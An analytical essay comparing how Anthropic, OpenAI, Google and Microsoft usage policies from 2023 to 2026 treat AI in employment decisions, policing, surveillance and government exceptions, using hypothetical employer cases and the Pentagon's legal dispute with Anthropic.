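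Vendors of hiring software probably gained the most. Under the 2023 ban, a company selling a tool that filtered out weak applicants could not be sure whether the tool made automated decisions. The 2024 policy explicitly allowed customers to screen résumés if they met the conditions.

Employers whose managers already made the decisions lost some freedom, because the reviewer now had to be a qualified professional. Anthropic did not explain what that meant in employment, where managers don't need a license to dismiss someone. A human-resources officer would presumably qualify, but a store manager with twenty years' experience and no training in personnel work might not.

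The 2024 policy also loosened the rule for mechanical decisions. Its human-review requirement covered advice, recommendations and "subjective decisions". If the chain automatically warns anyone who misses three shifts, the decision isn't subjective, so Anthropic probably encouraged human review but didn't require it. The 2023 ban had no exception for such decisions.

The disclosure condition required users to tell their "customers or end users" about the AI. This did little to protect a cashier facing dismissal by a chain that used an AI tool, because the cashier was neither a customer nor an end user. The end user was the manager, who already knew about the AI.

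Anthropic explained that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and require specialized expertise. That is a good reason to require review, but it does not explain why the company removed the ban, which the announcement did not mention. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now "Usage Policy")*, Anthropic's summary for customers, also described the high-risk uses as having additional requirements. Customers who read only the announcement and the summary would have expected stricter rules. Most employers did face stricter rules, but a chain that wanted to automate its missed-shift warnings was less restricted than before.

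### The consumer-facing limit of 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that its high-risk requirements applied when Claude's outputs were "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". It called this a clarification and attributed it to enterprises' growing use of Claude.

An employer's internal tool fits neither description. The cashier isn't a consumer of the chain's personnel software, and the chain and the cashier are not two businesses dealing with each other. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* read the announcement as exempting internal business use. Anthropic had not said that, but a journalist or a personnel department could easily read the announcement that way.

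The policy's wording suggests otherwise. As of March 2026, the clauses reproduced in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* required professional review of advice, recommendations and subjective decision-making "directly affecting individuals or consumers". A decision about whether to dismiss a cashier directly affects an individual, and the word "or" suggests that the individual need not also be a consumer.

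The announcement also supports the stricter reading, because it listed employment among the uses that need these safeguards. Employers make nearly all employment decisions internally. If Anthropic had exempted internal tools, the safeguards would have covered little more than services such as a job site that rejects applicants directly.

The chain could reply that it relied on Anthropic's own explanation. ConductAtlas also reads the rule narrowly, describing the duty as one that applies before a business gives advice to "end consumers", although the clause it quotes is wider. But the contract adopts the policy, not the announcement, so the chain probably needed a qualified professional to review its dismissals throughout. Anthropic, however, would have had to admit that its announcement was misleading.

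Anthropic's disclosure clause required users to tell people about the AI only if they presented its outputs "directly to individuals or consumers", and they had to do so at least at the beginning of each session. For example, a retail chain would have to disclose its use of Claude to a cashier who asked a Claude-based staff chatbot why their hours had changed, but not to one who heard of their dismissal from a manager.

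Anthropic's word "clarifying" is hard to accept because the review clause covered much the same decisions about workers as in 2024. The statement that the clause applied only to consumer-facing outputs therefore described a looser rule than the one in the text. An employer that believed the statement would have dropped a safeguard the policy still required.

### Anthropic's duties from November 2026

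The requirements in Anthropic's current policy apply to anyone who uses Claude to make what it calls a high-risk AI recommendation, with no exemption for dealings between businesses or for internal tools. The employment entry is also much longer than before. It covers screening, ranking and rejecting candidates, hiring, promotion and demotion, changes to shifts, hours or pay, and the evaluation of a worker's performance or behavior, including through discipline, suspension and dismissal.

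All three of the supermarket's questions are now plainly high-risk. Employers may be most surprised that shifts are included, because many think of scheduling as routine administration. If Claude suggests moving a cashier from Saturday to Tuesday, a qualified person has to review the suggestion before the chain acts on it. Claude can work out how many checkouts to open on Saturday without this review, because Anthropic excludes business operations that don't involve advice or decisions about a specific individual.

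The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output in the relevant field, and a license if the law requires one. An experienced store manager therefore has a much stronger case for being qualified than in 2024. The reviewer must also "meaningfully review" the recommendation and have authority to change it. A manager who signs off on forty names in two minutes would not meet the review requirement. A manager who studies every file but has orders from head office to follow Claude's ranking would lack the required authority.

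The chain must also clearly tell the cashier that AI produced the recommendation behind the decision. The clause doesn't require the chain to name Claude, give reasons or show the cashier the data. The policy sets no deadline for this disclosure, so a sentence in the dismissal letter may be enough. A handbook saying that the company "may use AI" is less likely to be enough, because it doesn't tell the cashier that AI was used in this case.

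Anthropic waives human review for a few decisions that are wholly favorable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for any employment decisions. A manager must therefore review a recommended promotion as well as a recommended demotion. This is sensible for promotions, since promoting one employee often means rejecting another, but it is harder to justify for a small raise that leaves no one else worse off.

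| | September 2023 | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May Claude decide alone? | No, if the user is a business | No, except perhaps by a mechanical rule | No under the review clause, except perhaps by a mechanical rule; the announcement suggested a wider exemption | No, except by a fixed rule that needs no judgment |
| Who must review? | No reviewer named for employment | A qualified professional in the field | A qualified professional in the field | A qualified person with authority to change the result |
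| Whom must the employer tell? | No duty specific to employment | Customers or end users | People to whom it presents the output directly | The worker whom the decision concerns |

Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it wanted to "clarify" its requirements for high-risk uses, giving health and finance as examples. Infobae's summary of the revision named the same two areas. An employer skimming either article might not have realized that the rules on its own staff had changed.

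"Clarify" is a fair description of the new review duty for employers that had always followed the review clause. But employers that had relied on the 2025 announcement now have to find a reviewer for every recommendation about a particular worker. Anthropic tightened its policy on disclosure by adding a duty to tell that worker, which is new for nearly all employers.

Marks & Clerk thought the rules on human oversight were perhaps the part of the revision most likely to attract lawyers' attention. The firm wrote that Anthropic "now requires" both oversight and transparency. That wording is misleading about oversight, which Anthropic has required for employment decisions since 2024, but the requirement to tell dismissed workers that AI was used is new.

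### Internal research, summaries and analysis

Anthropic excludes some work from these duties, including "internal drafting, research, summarization, or analysis" that is not the ultimate recommendation. This exclusion matters most to employers that investigate their staff, because much of an investigation is reading and summarizing records.

Suppose the supermarket suspects a cashier of recording false refunds and keeping the money. It could ask Claude to summarize six months of refunds by putting them in order and marking those with no customer receipt. It could also ask Claude to analyze whether the cashier records refunds more often than colleagues on the same shifts. In both cases, Claude helps a manager understand what happened without recommending what to do about it.

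If the manager asks Claude whether to dismiss the cashier, the answer is clearly a high-risk recommendation. Claude's answer is harder to classify if the manager asks whether the cashier's explanation is believable. That answer doesn't propose a penalty, but it does evaluate the cashier's behavior, which is enough for the employment entry to cover it. The chain would be wise to treat it as a recommendation too, especially if the case depends entirely on whether the manager believes the cashier.

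The chain could ask Claude for a forty-page analysis that supports dismissal on every page, but have a manager add the final recommendation by hand. Because of the word "ultimate", it could then argue that Claude had produced only internal analysis, and a literal reading would support this. But the entry covers evaluating a worker as well as dismissing one, so leaving out a single sentence shouldn't turn an evaluation into a summary. Anthropic offers no test for telling evaluations from summaries. A reasonable one would be whether the manager could read Claude's work and still have a real decision to make about the cashier's conduct.

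The exclusion mainly exempts the employer from disclosure. It has less effect on human review, since a manager normally decides the outcome of an investigation and an employer with a fair procedure will often meet the review duty anyway. The chain must tell the cashier that it used AI if Claude judged the cashier dishonest and the decision relied on that judgment, but not if Claude only sorted the refunds.

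Disclosure may apply even when the chain clears the cashier. If Claude recommends taking no action and a manager agrees, the cashier is still, on a literal reading, the subject of a decision based on a high-risk recommendation. The chain must then tell them about an investigation they may never have noticed. Anthropic waives neither duty here. An employer that wants to avoid telling the cashier could have Claude do only the sorting and counting.

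Two other exclusions apply after or alongside an investigation. Claude may carry out a decision a person has already made, for example by drafting the letter once the manager has chosen a final warning. It may also apply a fixed rule if it "exercises no judgment about the individual". The rule about three missed shifts qualifies if Claude only counts absences that a manager has already marked as unexcused, but not if Claude reads the cashier's text messages and decides whether a sick child is a good enough excuse.

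The bans that apply to all users still hold under these exclusions. An employer that searches a cashier's private messages without consent cannot defend the search by calling it internal research, because the exclusion removes only the review and disclosure requirements. Anthropic also reminds customers that they may not use Claude to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, so a prosecutor cannot ask Claude whether to charge the cashier, even though the employer can ask for help deciding whether to discipline them.

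### OpenAI's change from decisions to actions

OpenAI's 2023 policy banned automated determinations of eligibility for employment, credit, education and public assistance, as part of a list of activities likely to cause economic harm. "Eligibility" most naturally refers to getting a job, so the ban covered hiring decisions more clearly than dismissals. A separate ban on "high risk government decision-making", which gave law enforcement and migration as examples, did not cover private employers such as supermarkets.

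In January 2024 OpenAI banned high-stakes automated decisions in areas that affect a person's safety, rights or well-being, and named employment as one example. The new wording tightened the policy in this respect, because it covered dismissals and demotions much better than a rule on eligibility did. But the ban was in the rules for people building on OpenAI's services. It prohibited a software company from selling a tool that dismissed cashiers automatically, but didn't cover a manager who asked ChatGPT which cashiers to dismiss. OpenAI said it wanted to give clearer and more service-specific guidance, which explains the separate list of rules for builders but not the broader range of decisions.

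In its October 2025 policy, which applied to all users, OpenAI forbade the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", and employment was one of those areas. The rule therefore covered managers using ChatGPT, which fits the company's aim of having one set of policies for all its products. It also made explicit the role of human review, which the word "automated" had only implied. This gave careful employers some certainty, because they no longer had to wonder whether a model's recommendation made the whole decision automated.

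From 20 November 2026, OpenAI's rule refers to high-stakes "actions" instead of decisions. OpenAI says these include decisions, transactions, submissions and any other step that materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". Employment is still on the list of areas, but the list now begins with "such as", which suggests it is no longer complete.

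The change matters most for agents. Suppose a manager opens an investigation into the cashier's refunds, and an agent responds by blocking the cashier's staff card and canceling next week's shifts. Under the 2025 wording, the chain could argue that nobody had decided anything yet and the agent was only doing administration, even though the cashier would lose a week's pay. Under the new wording, a person has to review the cancellation because it materially affects the cashier.

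A manager probably doesn't have to approve every step separately. If the manager sees a list of the steps that follow a dismissal (stopping pay, closing the staff account, removing the cashier from the schedule) and approves them all, a person has reviewed those actions. The rule is a bigger problem for an employer whose agent chooses the later steps by itself.

OpenAI said the change "clarified" its requirements for high-stakes uses. It did in part, because the 2025 policy did not explain what made a decision high-stakes, and employers can now ask whether a step materially affects someone. A one-hour change to a shift might not. But the new wording also includes actions that carry out a decision or come before one, which the old text did not plainly cover, so OpenAI tightened the rule for employers that use agents. OpenAI gave no reason other than clarity in its summary, though the growing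 use of agents would be an obvious one.

Unlike Anthropic's rule, OpenAI's does not specify who must do the review or how thorough it must be, and it does not require employers to tell workers about the AI. But OpenAI's rule is stricter when the AI only applies a fixed rule. A supermarket may let Claude apply its fixed rule on missed shifts without human review. OpenAI has no such exception, so a person would have to review each automatic warning that could lead a cashier to lose pay or a job. A supermarket using OpenAI's models must also comply with OpenAI's separate ban on classifying people by their social behavior.

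### Google's condition of human supervision

Google's 2023 policy forbade automated decisions in areas that affect people's "material or individual rights or well-being", including employment. The rule appeared in a list of misleading uses, next to false claims of expertise, and did not mention human supervision.

Google's December 2024 policy forbids automated decisions in high-risk areas, including employment, if they have a "material detrimental effect on individual rights" and are made without human supervision. A supermarket can therefore use Google's models to automate employment decisions, as long as a person supervises.

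A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had always required human supervision, and that it had only moved some items to other categories and made some examples more explicit. Google did move the rule, which now appears among dangerous and illegal activities. The claim about supervision is harder to support. Google could argue that a decision was never "automated" in the 2023 sense if a person was involved, and that argument is persuasive when a manager makes the final decision.

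It works less well when supervision is more distant. Someone who watches a dashboard and can stop the system if it goes wrong is supervising it, even if they never open an individual cashier's file. The system's decisions are still automated, so the 2023 policy appeared to forbid them and the 2024 policy appears to allow them. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, requires a reviewer to examine each recommendation before the employer acts on it.

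Google loosened the rule in two other ways that its explanation does not mention. The 2023 text covered decisions affecting well-being, while the newer text covers only harm to rights. For example, taking away a cashier's Saturday shifts affects their well-being, but in many countries cashiers have no right to particular shifts. The newer rule also applies only to detrimental decisions, so a model could award bonuses without supervision, at least if nobody else is worse off as a result.

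### The delayed European duties

Marks & Clerk noted that Anthropic's rules on oversight and transparency resemble what regulators in several jurisdictions are beginning to expect. The closest example is the EU's AI Act, which classes certain AI systems used in employment as high-risk. These include systems for choosing among applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behavior. Anthropic's 2026 entry uses almost the same pair of words, performance and behavior, but the company has not said it took them from the Act.

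Under the Act, an employer using a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system. This duty to inform protects the cashier earlier than Anthropic's rule does, because telling the cashier in a dismissal letter would be too late to comply with the Act.

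These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as employment (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

For about a year before the AI Act's workplace duties apply, a supermarket in Lyon that uses Claude has to tell a dismissed cashier about the AI because of its contract with Anthropic. EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, as a dismissal clearly does. The law has exceptions, including for explicit consent, but an employer would struggle to obtain freely given consent from a cashier who needs the job.

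## Exceptions for governments and approved customers

A developer can relax a published rule for one customer by signing a contract with different restrictions. The published rule stays the same and still applies to everyone else. Governments often have the bargaining power to get such a contract, but few employers do.

A developer can also write an exception into the policy itself, or forbid a use unless it has approved the customer first.

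Suppose police believe that some crane drivers at a container port are helping smugglers. Detectives want a model to search the drivers' phone records and suggest whom to investigate. The port's operator, which employs the drivers, wants a model to search their work messages for the same reason.

### Anthropic's rules for the police

Anthropic's 2023 policy barred businesses from using Claude for law enforcement, with two exceptions for U.S. agencies. The agencies could use it for back-office work, such as accounting, call center support and summarizing documents. They could also use it to analyze data for "the location of missing persons and other applications", provided they did not impair anyone's civil liberties or human rights.

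Anthropic probably meant "other applications" to cover work similar to a search for a missing person. Read literally, though, the phrase nearly canceled the ban, because the detectives could have called almost any analysis another application. In June 2024 Anthropic changed the phrase to "other related applications", which tightened the rule and supports the narrower reading. It also removed the limit to U.S. agencies, which loosened the policy for police elsewhere. The company announced that police in more countries could use Claude, but it did not mention the tighter wording on data analysis.

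The 2024 ban covered any "official local, state or national law enforcement application". Because of the word "official", it didn't cover a private employer's inquiry, such as the port company's into its own drivers. The company still had to comply with the tracking clause.

Anthropic reworded these rules in September 2025 but said their substance had not changed. Gizmodo quoted the new section heading as referring to "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes", while the 2024 heading had covered law enforcement purposes in general. The current policy bans police applications that violate or impair people's liberty or rights, a clause that probably dates from the same revision.

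If so, the police no longer need an exception for each use, as they did under the 2024 text, and may use Claude for anything that no clause forbids. For example, a detective who wanted Claude to translate a witness's letter had no clear exception to rely on in 2024, because translating evidence is hardly back-office work, but would break no obvious rule now. The text became looser, even if Anthropic was already allowing such uses.

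Federal agencies were still unhappy with the policy. The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington*, citing the news site Semafor, reported that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. The restrictions affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Working for a government agency did not by itself qualify private contractors for an exception.

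Since November 2026, Anthropic has forbidden using Claude to "make or suggest decisions" in law enforcement or criminal justice. The decisions it lists range from whether to investigate someone to early release from prison. The 2024 clause covered only "determinations" and gave parole and sentencing as examples. Under that clause, detectives at a port could have argued that a list of likely smugglers determined nothing, because a person would still choose whom to pursue. That argument no longer works because the new clause also covers suggestions.

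Human review does not make the detectives' use of Claude permissible either, but the port company may ask Claude whether to dismiss the same driver if it meets certain conditions, including human review.

The clause covers a process, whoever the customer is, so it could also affect the port company. If the company asks Claude which drivers to discipline, it is making an employment decision. But if it asks which drivers the police should investigate and sends the police that list, Claude has arguably suggested a decision to investigate. The company would be safer giving the police its evidence and letting them choose the suspects.

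| Police use of Claude | September 2023 | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing documents, accounting | Allowed for U.S. agencies | Allowed, with no limit to U.S. agencies | No clause forbids it |
| Searching phone records for a missing person | Allowed for U.S. agencies if it respects civil liberties | Allowed on the same condition, with no limit to U.S. agencies | Apparently forbidden without the person's consent |
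| Suggesting whom to investigate | Forbidden, unless it counts as one of the "other applications" | Forbidden, unless related to a search for a missing person | Forbidden by name |

Anthropic's current policy no longer has the exception that allowed searches for missing persons, though this change may be an accident. The tracking clause requires consent even for searches of stored data, and it lists monitoring in police investigations as an example. A missing hiker cannot consent to a search of their phone records, and the policy's permission for legal research by police and courts doesn't cover one. Anthropic may well tolerate the search, but a cautious police force would want a contract that allows it.

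### The paragraph on government contracts

One archived copy of Anthropic's June 2024 policy has a paragraph, missing from the other archived copies, that lets Anthropic write contracts adapting its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic must first judge that the contract's own restrictions and safeguards are adequate to limit harm.

Anthropic most likely added the paragraph on 26 June 2024. One of the versions on Rijo's list took effect that day, and Anthropic announced the same day, in a post on government access to Claude, that it had written contractual exceptions for selected agencies. If so, the June policy lacked the paragraph for its first 20 days, and the longer copy's date of 6 June is wrong.

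Anthropic's current policy keeps the paragraph word for word, so the company can publicly ban suggesting whom to investigate and still sign a contract that lifts the ban for one agency.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, explains what the company considers when deciding whether to grant a government agency an exception. The criteria are whether its models suit the proposed use, what the agency has legal authority to do, and what safeguards would prevent misuse and mistakes. Anthropic also considers how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces and whether it is willing to keep talking to the company. The page gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what Anthropic may allow. Other restrictions remain, including those on domestic surveillance, weapons and "malicious cyber operations".

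The help page is misleading about what Anthropic had already allowed. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms that applied to the Pentagon's work in January 2026 permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic could say that a lawful military cyberattack isn't malicious, but few readers of the page would guess that the company had agreed to allow one.

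### From OpenAI's military ban to its approval rule

OpenAI's 2023 policy listed "military and warfare" among banned activities with a high risk of physical harm. In January 2024 the company deleted those words but kept its ban on developing or using weapons. The change clearly allowed uses such as scheduling staff at an army hospital, which the old rule arguably banned.

OpenAI does not mention the military in its policy's changelog entry. A spokesperson explained the deletion after The Intercept, a news site, reported it. OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and the company said it was unclear whether the old policy allowed such work.

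That would have justified an exception for cybersecurity, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also opened its services to military logistics, planning and intelligence work. The deletion loosened the policy, and customers who read only the changelog would have missed the change.

By October 2025, OpenAI required its own review and approval for national security or intelligence uses. This rule is stricter than the January 2024 text, because a defense ministry now needs OpenAI's approval first. It is still looser than the 2023 ban, because OpenAI can approve these uses.

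From 20 November 2026, the approval rule also covers law enforcement. Before then, the published policy did not require police forces to get OpenAI's approval, but they had to follow its other rules, including the one on human review of high-stakes decisions. OpenAI announced the new requirement, and its account matches the text, which is stricter than before.

Whether a customer needs approval depends on the purpose of the work. A police force probably doesn't need it to plan canteen menus with ChatGPT, but a private company probably does to build software for detectives. If the port company is searching to decide whom to discipline, its purpose is employment, but if detectives have asked it for a list of suspects, OpenAI could reasonably call the purpose law enforcement.

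### OpenAI's contract with the Department of War

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, use OpenAI models in classified systems "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract and lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

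The original contract language was weaker on surveillance than that list. It barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", where "these authorities" referred to a group of existing laws and directives. An office that bought Americans' location data from a broker and followed its own internal rules could have claimed its monitoring was both lawful and constrained.

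On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment that bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals, including deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data bought from commercial sources. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the services without a new agreement.

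Three days after OpenAI and the department agreed on the contract, an amendment tightened its terms as well as clarifying them. The original text had not plainly stopped the department from using purchased data. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible.

Because of the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", the restriction probably doesn't cover Americans' messages that turn up in a search aimed at foreigners. It also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only surveillance that is already illegal. The amendment's second sentence makes that argument harder because it prohibits a specific practice.

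The amendment protects only U.S. persons and nationals, while OpenAI's published policy forbids customers to monitor anyone's private information without that person's authorization, wherever the person lives. People outside those groups therefore have more protection on paper from an employer using ChatGPT than from the Department of War.

OpenAI also wrote that later changes in the law would not loosen the contract, because it refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today. The published wording supports this for autonomous weapons, where it cites a directive by its date, 25 January 2023. For surveillance, it cites laws such as the National Security Act of 1947, which Congress has amended many times. The published text does not say that the present version of the act will still apply if Congress amends it again, though unpublished parts of the contract may.

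OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, keeps control of its safety filters, and has staff with security clearances involved in the work. It argued that these measures protect its limits better than a usage policy alone. The California case gives that argument some support, because the court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its Pentagon terms and could not see directly how the department used Claude. But outsiders have only OpenAI's account of how well its controls work.

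### OpenAI's principles and its approved partners

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (8 July 2026) introduced principles for these partnerships and applied them to the existing Pentagon contract. The company had held listening sessions with staff and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process.

In its Principles for National Security Partnerships, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, which it defines as a government's surveillance of its own population or other people within its jurisdiction. The forbidden practices include "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection or monitoring and retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights. The definition does not cover surveillance of people in other countries, and OpenAI says it does not categorically exclude intelligence operations.

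On sensitive traits, the principles are looser than the published policy. The policy bars employers from using OpenAI's models to infer such traits for any purpose. The principles' ban on domestic surveillance covers a government that infers these traits about identifiable people and uses them to disadvantage those people. A government could argue that the principles allow inference alone, but it would still need an exception from the policy's stricter rule.

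OpenAI also bars customers from automating the decision that a person meets the legal standard for surveillance, arrest or detention. It requires people to exercise real judgment over such decisions and warns that reviewers may defer to a model or lack the time to check it. With approval, the detectives at the port could probably ask an OpenAI model which phone records look suspicious and then decide for themselves whom to investigate. Anthropic's policy forbids that request unless a government contract allows it.

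OpenAI gives priority to the United States and its allies, but being an ally is not enough to qualify, because the company also considers a partner's democratic governance, legal oversight and protection of individual rights. It expects its decisions to build up into "case law". It promises to share these precedents within the company, subject to legal and security limits, but has not promised to publish them. A police force applying for approval may therefore be unable to find out how OpenAI treated a similar request.

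OpenAI made this practice a general clause on approved uses in its November 2026 policy. The company may grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions" when an otherwise prohibited use benefits society and has appropriate safeguards. It considers who the partner is, the intended use, and what the partner promises in return. An approval covers only that partner, use and set of conditions, and OpenAI may require written terms.

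### Google's dropped pledge on surveillance

Google made its promise on surveillance in its AI Principles rather than in a usage policy. It published the principles in June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms". On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list, which had also ruled out weapons.

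Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reason in a company blog post. They wrote that countries were competing to lead in AI as geopolitics grew more complex, and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals.

This explains the end of the weapons pledge better than the end of the surveillance pledge. The old wording already allowed surveillance that respected international norms, so Google could have helped a democracy that followed them. Google also dropped the pledge for all governments, not only democratic ones. The new principles refer to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but they no longer list surveillance among the things Google will not build.

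Human Rights Watch criticized Google for abandoning limits it had set for itself, and argued that the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Amnesty International warned that AI could support mass surveillance and lethal weapons. Google's Prohibited Use Policy still banned customers from tracking people without their consent, so the change did not let employers track workers that way. But the customer policy does not replace the limits that the AI Principles had placed on what Google itself would build.

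### Whether a private employer could qualify

The port company's best chance of an exception is with OpenAI, whose clause refers to "partners" without limiting them to governments. The company could argue that finding smugglers benefits society, offer to search only the messages of drivers who worked on suspicious nights, and promise to have an independent lawyer review every result. An employer that wants to know which staff are looking for other jobs would struggle to name any benefit to society.

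A private employer is eligible for an exception under OpenAI's clause but has little reason to expect approval for monitoring its staff. The clause covers only "certain restrictions" and does not list them, so an applicant can't tell whether they include the privacy rules. OpenAI's one example concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement. The word "partner" also suggests a closer relationship than most businesses have with OpenAI.

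Anthropic's paragraph on government contracts does not cover the port company, which is not a governmental customer. A city-owned port might qualify, since it is both a public body and an employer. It would still have to convince Anthropic that monitoring its crane drivers is part of its public mission, and the help page lists domestic surveillance among the restrictions that remain in force.

A private company can work under a government's exception if it serves that government. The Pentagon accessed Claude through Anthropic's partner platforms, which accepted the Pentagon's special terms. Those terms covered the Pentagon's work, so they would not have let a partner use Claude to read its own employees' messages.

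Anthropic lets private customers apply for adjusted safeguards through programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Approved customers can then use Claude for legitimate work it might otherwise block, such as testing a port's network for weaknesses. The programs don't offer an exception to the rules on tracking people.

The port company could make the same argument to Google, whose exception for uses that benefit the public does not exclude private companies. However, Google does not say what safeguards it would expect.

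### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon already had an exception to Anthropic's usage policy when their dispute began. It had used Claude since March 2025 under terms much looser than the public policy. In fall 2025 it asked Anthropic to remove all remaining restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

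In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. In early March the department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which kept military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

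Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions. It said that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so limiting use to what is "lawful" would not protect Americans enough. It offered to help the department switch to another supplier. In court, it argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety.

The government's main argument is that military decisions belong to officials who answer to the public. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, objected to a supplier keeping a "private veto over lawful operations" after it has become part of military systems. The department also said it could no longer trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models.

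Both arguments have some merit. Voters can remove a government but not the managers of a software company. But a company that refuses to sell a product for one purpose does not control the army, which can buy from somebody else. Hegseth said in the February meeting that the department had many other suppliers. That makes ending the contract easier to defend than treating Anthropic as a threat.

A California judge blocked the government's ban in March 2026, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported that the appeals judges gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

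On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. It also threw out the designation made under one of the two laws, which applies only when there is a risk of sabotage by an adversary. The judge accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind this designation also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a defense system using Claude might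 fail when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

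Also on 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, defended the designation on television. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The public policy does restrict both, so his complaint would be more apt from a weapons manufacturer with an ordinary Claude account. But the court record shows that Anthropic had offered the Pentagon a contract with only two restrictions, neither of them a general ban on those uses.

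The dispute shows how much of a usage policy a large enough customer can negotiate away. Anthropic was willing to drop nearly all its restrictions for the Pentagon, but the two sides could not agree on the remaining two. Hegseth's order puts the same pressure on every developer that wants the department's business, and OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording on the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

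If the appeals ruling stands, a developer that trains its model to obey a restriction may face more legal risk than one that only writes the restriction into a contract. That would give companies selling to the Pentagon a reason to leave such restrictions out of their models, even though restrictions work best there. OpenAI's safety filters appear to avoid this risk because the Pentagon agreed to them in advance.

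This pressure has not yet loosened the rules for ordinary customers. Anthropic tightened its public clauses on policing and tracking in November 2026, while still asking the court for a rehearing, so employers without government contracts face stricter rules than they did before the dispute began.

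## Rules for models reached through cloud services or downloaded

Many employers have no contract with the company that made the model they use. Some rent the model from a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon. Others download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it on their own computers. Two employers using the same model to monitor their staff may therefore have agreed to quite different rules.

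Suppose a hotel group wants to use a model to find out which housekeepers take long breaks. The model would analyze their messages to the front desk and the door-card records of when they enter and leave each room. A staff notice mentions the monitoring, but nobody has asked the housekeepers to agree to it.

### Microsoft's consent rule

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. In 2024, its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* prohibited customers from using the models, without a person's "valid consent", for ongoing surveillance, for persistent tracking, or to identify the person in real time or near real time. The rule covered any personal information, including faces and door-card numbers.

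If the hotel group had run the model every night, its notice would not have been enough. A single search of last month's records is harder to classify, because "ongoing" and "persistent" both describe something that continues. Since Anthropic changed its own tracking clause in November 2026, users can no longer argue that a single search falls outside it, but they can still argue this under Microsoft's wording.

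The word "valid" suggests that the law decides whether consent counts, so a signature that is enough in Ohio may not be enough in Spain. Anthropic's tracking clause lacks the word, which leaves more room to argue about what consent means.

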